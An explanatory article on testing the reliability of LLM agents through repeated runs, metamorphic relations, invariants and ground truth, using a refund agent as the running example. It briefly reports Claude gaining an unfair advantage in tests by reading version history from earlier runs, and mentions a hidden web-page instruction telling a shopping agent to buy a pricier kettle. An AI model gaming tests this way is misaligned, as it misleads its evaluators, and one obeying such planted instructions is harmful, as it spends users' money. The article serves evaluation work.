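# Testing the Reliability of LLM Agents with Metamorphic Tests, Invariants and Ground Truth

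## What has to be tested, and why correct answers are hard to come by

An LLM agent is a large language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can book flights, edit files and move money, so its mistakes have consequences outside the conversation. Companies that put agents in front of customers need a way to find out whether the agents are reliable. Software testers have worked on the same question for ordinary programs for half a century, and much of their vocabulary also applies to agents. In both cases, the central difficulty is that the tester often does not know the right answer.

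### A refund agent and three ways it can fail

An online shop, for example, might use an agent to handle returns. The agent has tools for looking up an order, verifying that the customer is the person who placed it, and issuing a refund. Under the shop's policy, customers can return goods, including sale items, within 30 days of delivery, and the agent must verify a customer's identity before it refunds anything.

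One complete attempt by an agent at one task is a run. Suppose a customer wants to send back a kettle that arrived 12 days ago. A good run might look like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Looks up order 4417 | Kettle, $40, arrived 12 days ago |
| 2 | Verifies the customer with a code sent to the account's email address | Code matches |
| 3 | Issues a refund of $40 | Payment system accepts |
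| 4 | Tells the customer that the money is on its way | |

The trace of a run is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is the condition of the outside system when the run finishes, here the shop's payment records. The two can conflict. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a successful booking. The agent succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

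Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, write the trace as one long string:

τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening material (the shop's instructions and the customer's request), G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is what the tools return, and ⊕ means joining end to end. In agents that keep the whole conversation, the model generates each G from everything to its left, so a mistake at step 1 stays in the input until the run ends.

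An agent test measures the model together with the software around it, usually called a scaffold or harness, which passes instructions to the model and relays its tool calls. If the shop rewrites the instructions or swaps a tool, old test results may no longer apply.

Suppose the agent tells one customer that she has 30 days to return a jacket, and tells another, who asks the same question about the same jacket, that he has 60. At least one answer must be wrong, and anyone who sees both can tell without reading the policy. This is an inconsistency, which means that results differ between runs when they should agree.

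In a different run, the agent issues a refund before verifying the customer's identity. The customer is genuine and the amount is right, so the payment records look the same as after a good run. But an agent that works in this order could refund a thief next time. A run that breaks a written rule is a rule violation, even if its final answer is right. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say that any definition of failure must cover unacceptable processes, such as policy violations and unauthorized actions, as well as incorrect outcomes.

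Finally, the agent tells every customer, however they phrase the question, that the shop does not take back sale items, although it does. The replies alone don't reveal the mistake, because many shops have such a rule and the agent never contradicts itself. This is a stable error, a plausible wrong result that an agent repeats across runs and rewordings.

Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. One customer's complaint doesn't show whether a chatbot misinforms everyone who asks or only some of them, and the two problems need different tests.

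### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether the result of a test is correct. The term goes back to Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978). In a 1981 survey, quoted by the software tester Michael Bolton on his site DevelopSense, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness". It could be a table, a set of hand-calculated values, the results of a simulation, or an informal statement of requirements.

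A payroll program is easy to test because an accountant can compute a few salaries by hand and compare them with the output. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper "On Testing Non-Testable Programs" drew attention to programs that can't be tested this way. People write some programs precisely because nobody knows the answer. A year earlier, Weyuker and Davis had proposed a partial solution, which was to have a second team write the program independently and compare the outputs. They called the second version a pseudo-oracle. If the outputs differ, at least one version is wrong, but matching outputs can also be wrong if both teams made the same mistake.

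Weyuker also observed that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one. Bolton gives the example of the cosine function, whose values lie between −1 and 1, so anyone can reject 4.2 as the cosine of 72 without working out the true value. Much of agent testing depends on rejecting wrong answers in this way.

In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues reviewed the literature since Howden and defined the test oracle formally. Their oracle D is a function that takes a record of what the tester did to the system and then observed, and returns true (acceptable) or false. D is a partial function, so it returns no verdict for some records. They also define an ideal oracle G, the ground truth, which covers every case and is always right, but they say nobody can know G outside trivial cases. The oracle problem is how to tell correct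 from incorrect behaviour for a given input when G is unavailable.

Barr and colleagues sort the available substitutes by where the information comes from. A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of what the system should do, such as the shop's return policy written as code. A derived oracle comes from other evidence, such as last month's version of the agent. An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge that applies to nearly any program, for instance that a crash is a bad sign. Where none of these is adequate, a person such as the support manager has to read the trace and judge it.

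People who test agents use "ground truth" in a more modest sense than this, to mean a correct answer or end state that someone has established independently of the agent. The recorded answer can still be wrong. Bolton points out that reference documents go out of date and that experts forget things. If the shop changed its policy last week and the test suite still contains the old one, an agent that correctly applies the new policy will fail the test.

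### Why agents make the problem worse

Many tasks given to agents have no single correct result. The question "How long do I have to return this?" has one, but a request from an angry customer whose parcel arrived 31 days ago may not. Refusing the return follows the policy, and perhaps so does refusing it but offering a discount voucher. Two managers at the same shop could disagree about which is better. Research reports are even harder to judge. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a report is comprehensive, and that its source material keeps changing.

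Even when the result is clear, an agent can usually reach it in several acceptable ways. The refund agent may look up the order before or after verifying the customer. Anthropic advises against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not think of, and recommends that testers generally grade what the agent produced. This advice is sensible, but a tester who followed it to the letter would pass the run in which the agent issued the refund before checking the customer's identity, because the end state is correct. Somebody who knows the business has to say which orderings matter. Anthropic's own sample task for a refund agent does list identity verification among the required tool calls.

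Side effects also make agents harder to test. Testing the refund agent on the live system would pay out real money, so testers build a simulated shop. They also have to restore it before each run, which Barr and colleagues call a reliable reset. If they forget, the customer already has the $40 when the second run on order 4417 starts, and the correct behaviour is now to refuse. Data left over from earlier runs can also make an agent look better than it is. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier runs.

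Then there is the fact that the same agent, given the same task in the same starting state, may do different things. Most of this variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token i in its vocabulary it computes a score z_i, and it converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A high temperature, T, makes the probabilities more equal, while a value near zero puts almost all the weight on the token with the highest score. Most providers set T to 1 by default, according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026). Some models do not let users change it, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) mentions GPT-5 as an example.

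At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). In theory this removes all chance, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial model services still return different outputs for the same input. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 at each step. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

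A model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token, and their order depends on how the server organises its work. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software may split up the sums differently when the batch size changes. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines post's main conclusion that nearly all such services are nondeterministic primarily because the server load, and with it the batch size, varies unpredictably. The type and number of graphics processors can also change greedy output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which recommends higher numerical precision as a remedy.

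Usually the rounding changes nothing, because the top token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens are almost tied, it can reverse their order. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that continues with "eggs" in one execution and "butter" in another. For the refund agent, the near-tie might be between looking up the order and asking the customer for more details. The two runs then have different traces, and because the model reads the trace before each step, they can diverge widely.

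Tools also add variation when a search returns new results or a database responds too slowly. Researchers can prevent this by using simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, as *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* does. Those who run a model on their own servers can also make the model itself repeatable, though somewhat slower, with software such as that described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026) still listed both sampling and server batching as reasons why its agents might succeed or fail by chance.

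Perfect repeatability would be of limited help to the shop, because customers word their messages differently, and a fully deterministic agent could still answer "30 days" to one phrasing and "60 days" to another. It would also keep turning away sale items.

### Four ways to test without knowing everything

Testers have responded with approaches that differ mainly in how much the tester must know beforehand. The least demanding is repetition, in which the tester gives the agent the same task several times from the same starting state and compares the results. The tester needs a way to decide when two results count as the same, but doesn't need to know the correct answer.

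Metamorphic testing also varies the input. The tester changes a request in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether the results are related as expected. For example, a customer who returns two identical kettles should get twice the refund for one. The tester has to know that the refund should double, but not the price of a kettle.

A tester can also check each run against invariants, which are rules that every acceptable run must satisfy. One example is "No refund before a successful identity check." A program can search the trace for violations, but someone must first write the rules precisely enough for the program to apply them.

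Ground-truth evaluation compares the agent's result with the correct answer or end state. It requires the most knowledge because the tester needs a correct result for every task and has to keep them all up to date.

The sale-items error shows why the extra knowledge can be worth the effort of acquiring. Repeating or rewording the question will never expose the error. A metamorphic test that swaps a sale item for a full-price one would expose it, but only a tester who already knows that the policy treats them alike would think to require the same answer for both.

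Any of these tests can go wrong in two ways. A missed failure occurs when the test passes an agent that did something wrong, and a false alarm occurs when the test reports a failure though the agent did nothing wrong. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, an oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, so it misses no failures. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct, so it raises no false alarms. *OASIs*, by Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, uses the more familiar names false negative and false positive, and offers a tool that searches for both defects in the oracles of Java programs.

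In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete, and reducing false alarms often increases missed errors, and vice versa. A test that compares the refund agent's replies word for word will raise a false alarm when one reply contains "30 days" and the next "thirty days". A looser test that checks only whether both replies mention a return period will miss the error when one gives 30 days and the other 60.

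## Repeating the same task to see whether the agent agrees with itself

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent ten times on order 4417, restoring the simulated shop before each run. It can then compare the ten replies, traces or end states without knowing the right answer. Most published studies instead mark each run as a success or a failure, which takes an answer key, and then look at how often the marks agree.

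### The case for separating reliability from accuracy

Tests of agents usually report accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly, often from a single run per task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies also need to know how an agent fails. In its example, an airline agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If approval is correct and the agent is this erratic on every request, its accuracy is 60%. Another agent with 60% accuracy might handle six requests in ten correctly every time and always fail on the other four. The airline could identify those four and send them to its staff, but this wouldn't work for the first agent because it may fail on any request.

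The group, based at Princeton University, borrows from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which engineers do not certify a machine on its average performance. It divides reliability into consistency (the agent behaves the same way when a task is repeated), robustness (it copes with changed conditions), predictability (its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (its failures do limited harm). How reliable an agent needs to be depends on who checks its work. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful coding assistant, because a programmer reviews what it writes, but it may be unacceptable if it handles customers' money without review.

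Until agents are perfect, two with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. One objection to testing for consistency is that agents will become reliable anyway as they improve, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents, but reply that current ones are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

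Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one. The group replies that users can weight each property as they like, or leave it out. That seems fair, but it means no single reliability score will suit everyone.

The meaning of "reliability" is also disputed. In classical engineering, it is the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they can't yet apply this definition to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will face, or what conditions it will work under. They offer their measures as a provisional substitute. An agent that wrongly turns away every sale item gets a perfect score on their consistency measure, though it is unreliable by the classical definition.

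### Scoring repeated runs

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks that grades each run by its final database, introduced a measure called pass^k ("pass hat k"). This is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds on task t with probability p_t, and there are T tasks, then

pass^k = (1/T) Σ_t p_t^k

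An older measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function, test them all and keep one that works. It is a poor measure for refunds, because the shop can't issue ten and keep only the right one.

Since the true p_t is unknown, testers estimate pass^k from n runs, of which c succeeded. The standard estimate is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, the estimate is 15/28, or 0.54. Squaring 6/8 instead gives 0.56, and this method overestimates pass^k on average.

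*Bank-World* (2026), which reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, notes that pass^k predicts future runs only if the attempts are independent and conditions stay the same. Data left over from an earlier run would break this assumption. A small number of runs can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a perfect record does not establish a success probability of one. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will succeed in five out of five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

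Rabanser and colleagues use a different score, which they call outcome consistency:

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a success-or-failure result, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Here too, few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs, an agent with a one-half chance of success scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

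### Three agents with 90% accuracy

The two scores are easiest to compare on invented agents that all have the same accuracy.

| Agent | Success rate on each task | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 on every task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| B | 1.0 on half the tasks, 0.8 on the other half | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| C | 1.0 on 90% of tasks, 0 on the other 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

For agent A, pass^8 is 0.9⁸ = 0.43 and outcome consistency is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. For agent B, averaging over the two halves gives a pass^8 of (1 + 0.8⁸)/2 = 0.58 and an outcome consistency of (1 + 0.6²)/2 = 0.68. Agent C completes all eight runs on nine tasks in ten and none on the rest, so its pass^8 is 0.90. Its outcome consistency is 1 because a task it always fails scores (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, the same as a task it always completes.

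Agent C fails the same tenth of its tasks every time, so repeating them will not lower its consistency score of 1.00. If those tasks are questions about sale items, every customer who asks one gets a wrong answer. An agent that failed every task would also score 1.00.

Repeating a question can't expose an error that the agent makes every time, which weakens one of the Princeton group's arguments. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that their measures would have given early warning of several public failures, including a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They expect that repeated questions would have produced different answers. They may be right, but repetition would have missed the problem if the chatbot gave everyone the same illegal advice.

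Accuracy also limits how low outcome consistency can be. At accuracy a, the minimum is (2a − 1)², which is the score of an agent like A that is equally good at every task. That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The objection that capable agents will be consistent anyway therefore becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%, although at 60% the score can still take almost any value.

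pass^8 measures repeated attempts at the same task, not the chance of serving eight customers in a row without a mistake. If the customers bring random requests from the whole set of tasks, that chance is 0.43 for all three agents. The agents differ in how their mistakes are spread across requests. Agent C always fails on the same requests, so a tester with an answer key can find and fix those failures. Until then, customers with those requests will never get the right answer, however many times they try.

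### Comparing traces and costs

Two runs may both succeed while taking very different actions, and a tester can compare their traces without an answer key. Rabanser and colleagues call the similarity between traces trajectory consistency. One version compares how often each type of action occurs in the two runs. The other accounts for order by counting the edits needed to turn one list of actions into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1.

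Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, verifies the customer and pays in one run, and swaps the first two steps in the next. The mix of actions is the same, so the first version gives a score of 1. Turning one list into the other takes two substitutions in a list of three, so the version that considers sequence gives 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The shop's policy allows either sequence, so treating the low score as a failure would be a false alarm. The group suggests leaving trajectory consistency out where variety is useful, though an auditor who has to follow what the agent did may still want it.

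Resource consistency measures how much a run's use of money, time or tool calls varies when the task is repeated. The group divides the standard deviation for each resource by its mean, averages the results and converts the average, v, into a score, exp(−v). If tokens are the only resource measured, and runs use 10,000 on average with a standard deviation of 5,000, v is 0.5 and the score is 0.61. Lower scores indicate more variation, which matters mainly to whoever pays for the runs.

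### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. The models worked on the 165 questions of GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The group left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

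Each agent attempted each task five times. The group set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that deliberate randomness would not cause the differences between runs. The group also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reword every task in five ways, imitating the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. In other runs, the group injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls, or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". It measured robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.75.

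Outcome consistency was low throughout, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. The agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which the group calls a "what but not when" pattern. Their token use and computing time also varied considerably, especially on GAIA. Consistency was generally higher on τ-bench, where the tools are more structured.

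Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The group suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score well partly because they fail consistently, since a model that always fails a task scores as high as one that always succeeds. The group offers consistent failure as the explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder GAIA questions than on easier ones.

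Models' scores differed much more with reworded instructions than with faults. Most models scored close to the maximum with faulty tools and changed formats. With reworded instructions, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because τ-bench offers few valid sequences of tool calls, which limits the effect of a slight misreading, while on GAIA a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a completely different web search.

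The contrast between faults and rewording is probably less striking than it looks. In the paper's pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault therefore survives all three with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agents saw an error in only about 2% of calls. At least one sample rewording also makes the task easier. The original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, while the rewording names Paris, which spares the agent two steps.

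The study's main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so the average had less room to rise than accuracy did. The outcome consistency results don't have this problem and are better evidence for the group's case.

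The group lists further limitations. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the group used only one scaffold for each. A temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. With only 26 tasks from τ-bench, each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Some of the variation on that benchmark may come from the language model that plays the customer, which can word its messages differently in each run.

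### Same tools, different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, by the independent researcher Abel Yagubyan, shows in more detail what changes between runs. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each performed 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1, which produced 1,140 traces. A typical task was to find a colleague's email address and send a message about a meeting.

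Yagubyan used the Princeton group's edit-counting method to compare the order of the tools between runs, and found an average agreement of 0.87. Agreement on the arguments, the details that the agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a search phrase, was only 0.69. Argument agreement at each step is the number of details that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

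The gap between 0.87 and 0.69 is partly due to how strict the comparison is. "Alice" and "alice" count as different arguments even if the contact list ignores capitalization. An extra tool call early in one run also shifts the later calls, so identical ones no longer line up. Judging whether such differences do any harm requires knowing which runs were correct.

The agents were less consistent on vague requests. Argument agreement was 0.52 on tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. A vague request may have several good answers, so inconsistency on one isn't necessarily the agent's fault.

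Yagubyan also found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the tasks classed as hard took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of the run. The short tasks may also explain why the order of tools was so stable here but varied in the Princeton group's study, since longer tasks leave more room to rearrange the steps.

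### Easy questions, asked again and again

The models in both studies are now several releases old. The best recent evidence on repeated runs concerns models answering single questions without tools, so it doesn't cover what can go wrong between tool calls. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) presents Google DeepMind's benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The group asked each of 18 models every question six times.

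From the six answers they estimated pass^4 for each question. They then multiplied the results for the four questions in a family, which gives the probability that a model answers all 16 times correctly. Small differences in accuracy became large ones:

| Model | Accuracy on single tries | All 16 answers in a family correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
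| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

These figures don't describe everyday use, because the benchmark consists only of questions that are easy for people and that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed at least once. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, working without calculators or other aids.

The evidence from Kelly and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that the leading models rarely fail for lack of ability. In nearly every family, these models gave at least one correct answer in 16 tries, but the tries cover four different questions. A model that always miscounts the mugs in one picture can pass by counting them correctly in another. By the group's own figures, about half of the shortfall, averaged over the models, came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions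 that it sometimes got right.

Many of the consistent failures are common across models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though the researchers had checked it by hand and found it unambiguous.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results come close to those of the invented agent C. It had a 97.9% probability of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% probability of doing so all four times. Its answers almost never changed between tries, so nearly all its errors were stable. When the group set the model to reason less before answering, the first figure was still 97.9% but the second fell to 90.7%. For this model, extra reasoning made the answers more consistent but did not reduce the share of questions it always got wrong.

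## Comparing behaviour on related inputs: metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a planned way and checks whether the results relate to each other as expected. This can expose a refund agent that always answers "30 days" to one phrasing of a question and always answers "60 days" to another. Repeating a request word for word can't reveal that inconsistency.

### The argument from contradiction

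Metamorphic testing began with ordinary software. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed that testers usually ignored tests that passed, and proposed using them to create new tests. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the program reports that the shortest route from c to a has length 34, that answer is hard to check in a large network. But if every link works in both directions, the program should also report 34 for the shortest route from a to c. If the route goes through b, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a should add up to 34. In the example, these extra runs expose a mistake in one line of the program without anyone working out the true distance.

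If two results can't both be right, a tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) applies this reasoning to software that uses LLMs. Terragni argues that hiring people to label the correct answers for millions of inputs is rarely feasible, whereas a tester can write a relation once and apply it to any number of automatically generated pairs. The shop could reword every message it received last year and compare the agent's decisions on each pair, without anyone working out the correct refunds. Terragni's group has run over half a million such tests on language models, though some of the reported failures were false alarms. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system and rerunning them whenever the model or its instructions change.

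A contradiction proves a fault only if the two inputs are equivalent or differ exactly as the tester intended. "Can I return the kettle?" and "Can I send the kettle back?" are the same request, but "Can I swap the kettle?" is a request for an exchange. The question must also have a single right answer, which rules out cases like the angry customer's late return. Finally, conditions must stay the same between runs, so the tester has to restore the simulated shop. Even then, a test that starts on the thirtieth day after delivery and finishes after midnight may produce two different answers that are both right.

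Where these premises hold, contradictions also set a minimum for the error rate. If 18 out of 100 pairs disagree, each of those 18 contains at least one wrong run, so at least 18 of the 200 runs, or 9%, are wrong. In general, if a share d of the pairs disagree, the error rate is at least d/2. Contradictions don't give an upper limit, because an agent with a stable error, such as the one about sale items, may never contradict itself.

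### From a relation to a test

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, survey 93 studies and give a formal definition. (T. Y. Chen, who introduced the method in 1998, is a co-author.) Let f be the system under test, which turns inputs from a set X into outputs from a set Y. A metamorphic relation R covers two or more inputs together with their outputs:

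R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2

Usually it takes the form of an implication, which is how Terragni writes it:

R_i(x₁, …, x_n) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), …, f(x_n))

R_i is the relation between the inputs, and R_o is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. The original inputs are called source inputs, and the inputs the tester makes from them are called follow-up inputs. In the more general form, a follow-up input can also depend on an earlier output. In the network example, the tester knows to ask about b only because the program's first route went through it.

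A relation has to hold for every correct system. For a program that computes sines, one such relation is sin(π − x) = sin x. For the refund agent, a tester might require that two wordings of the same request, from the same starting state, lead to the same payment records.

| Step | Sine program | Refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a source input | x = 1 | "I'd like to return the kettle from order 4417." |
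| Make a follow-up input | π − 1 ≈ 2.1416 | "kettle isnt for me, order 4417, can i get my money back" |
| Run the system on both | 0.8415 and 0.8451 | A $40 refund in one run, none in the other |
| Check the relation | The outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong | The payment records should match, so at least one run is wrong |

The sine of 1 is 0.8415, so the program's second output is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal which output is wrong. A pass wouldn't prove the program correct either. A program that always returned twice the sine would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x but fail sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³ x, so it helps to test several relations.

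Testing agents takes more care than testing sine programs because agents change the systems they work in. Chen and colleagues warned in 1998 that follow-up tests on a system already in use must not modify its database. The shop should therefore run both versions of the message in its simulated copy, even if the source message comes from a real customer.

### Four kinds of relation

The best-known forerunner of these tests for language software is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They argued that accuracy on held-out examples often overestimates how good a model is. CheckList combines a grid of linguistic abilities and test types with a tool that generates many test cases quickly. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the test types: minimum functionality tests check a single behaviour with simple examples, invariance tests change an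 input in a way that should not affect the answer, and directional expectation tests change it in a way that should alter the answer in a certain direction. In one user study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. In another, the team behind a commercial product found new bugs in a model it had already tested extensively.

Four kinds of relation are worth distinguishing for agents. An invariance relation requires the same result after a change that shouldn't matter. The refund should stay at $40 if the customer makes typos, mentions the weather or has a different name. Terragni suggests that when several agents share a task, the order in which the software calls them should not change the final answer, under well-defined constraints. Invariance is a weak test on its own, because an agent that refunds everybody would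 pass every time.

A difference relation catches that agent by requiring the result to change. If the tester moves the kettle's delivery date from 12 days ago to 45 days ago, the agent must stop granting the refund. To write this test, someone has to know that the limit lies between 12 and 45 days.

A directional relation requires a change in the input to move the result in a given direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, an agent that accepts a return 25 days after delivery must also accept the same return after 10 days. To write this test, the tester needs to know that waiting longer never helps the customer, but doesn't need to know the return deadline.

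A logical relation connects the answers to different questions. For example, if the agent says that the shop takes back all kitchen goods, it shouldn't also say that the shop refuses kettles. Checking some of these relations takes more than two runs. Zheng and colleagues describe tests of tax software that compare how quickly the tax rises across several taxpayers. These tests can reveal mistakes in the tax brackets that no single tax return would show.

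A plausible relation can still be false. The survey gives the example that replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change the sentiment a system assigns. This holds if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but not if the system gives star ratings. Similarly, the refund for two kettles should be twice the refund for one, unless the customer bought the second at half price.

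Testers can also change a whole conversation or the material an agent reads. Among the tools in the survey, Mortar shuffles, removes or duplicates rounds of a dialogue. ASSURE tests browser extensions with manipulations such as hidden text on a web page. For example, a shopping agent should buy the same kettle whether or not the page contains a hidden instruction to buy a more expensive one.

### Comparing what the agent did

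Yagubyan found that the wording of an agent's reply usually changes even when the request doesn't, so the shop should compare end states instead of replies. It should check that the same customer got the same amount back for the same order. The comparison must ignore details that may legitimately differ, such as timestamps and payment reference numbers.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) calls such relations action metamorphic relations. Each is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ rewrites the task description and ψ states how the two final states should be related. The rewrites include synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details, mid-task corrections, and different date formats. Most should leave the outcome unchanged.

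The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta ran 1,280 episodes with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two kinds of scaffold. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original descriptions to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording tested, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to about 88.8%.

The failure counts are small. Gemini's percentages correspond to 5 and 19 failures, each out of 160 episodes. Each task accounts for eight of those episodes, so two tasks with confusing rewrites could explain the whole drop. Both models are also several generations old.

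ReliabilityBench isn't quite a metamorphic test either, because it doesn't compare the two final states with each other. A program checks each one against the known goal. In one task the agent has to book Bob the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the program checks whether Bob has a confirmed seat on flight AA-500. The formal relation is

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

where S₀ is the starting state, S_f and S′_f are the final states after the original and the reworded request, and v is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that books the wrong flight both times satisfies this equation, since 0 = 0. What Gupta measured is how much accuracy falls when the wording changes. That is worth knowing, but it takes a correct answer for every task. A tester without one could check whether Bob ends up on the same flight both times, and would need to allow for two flights at the same price.

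Rewording had less effect in *AgentRobustBench*, by Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026). They tested 21 models, mostly small open ones, on 199 short tool-calling tasks and variations of them. Typos and rewording lowered each model's score by less than five percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered scores by about 40 points on average. Most of Gupta's tasks took several tool calls, which may have given a slight misreading more chances to lead to larger errors.

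Temporary errors, such as timeouts, lowered the models' scores in AgentRobustBench by about 30 points, but faults had little effect in the Princeton study. The difference is probably due to the set-up. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail every time and left the model to retry, whereas in the Princeton group's pseudocode the software retries before the agent sees an error.

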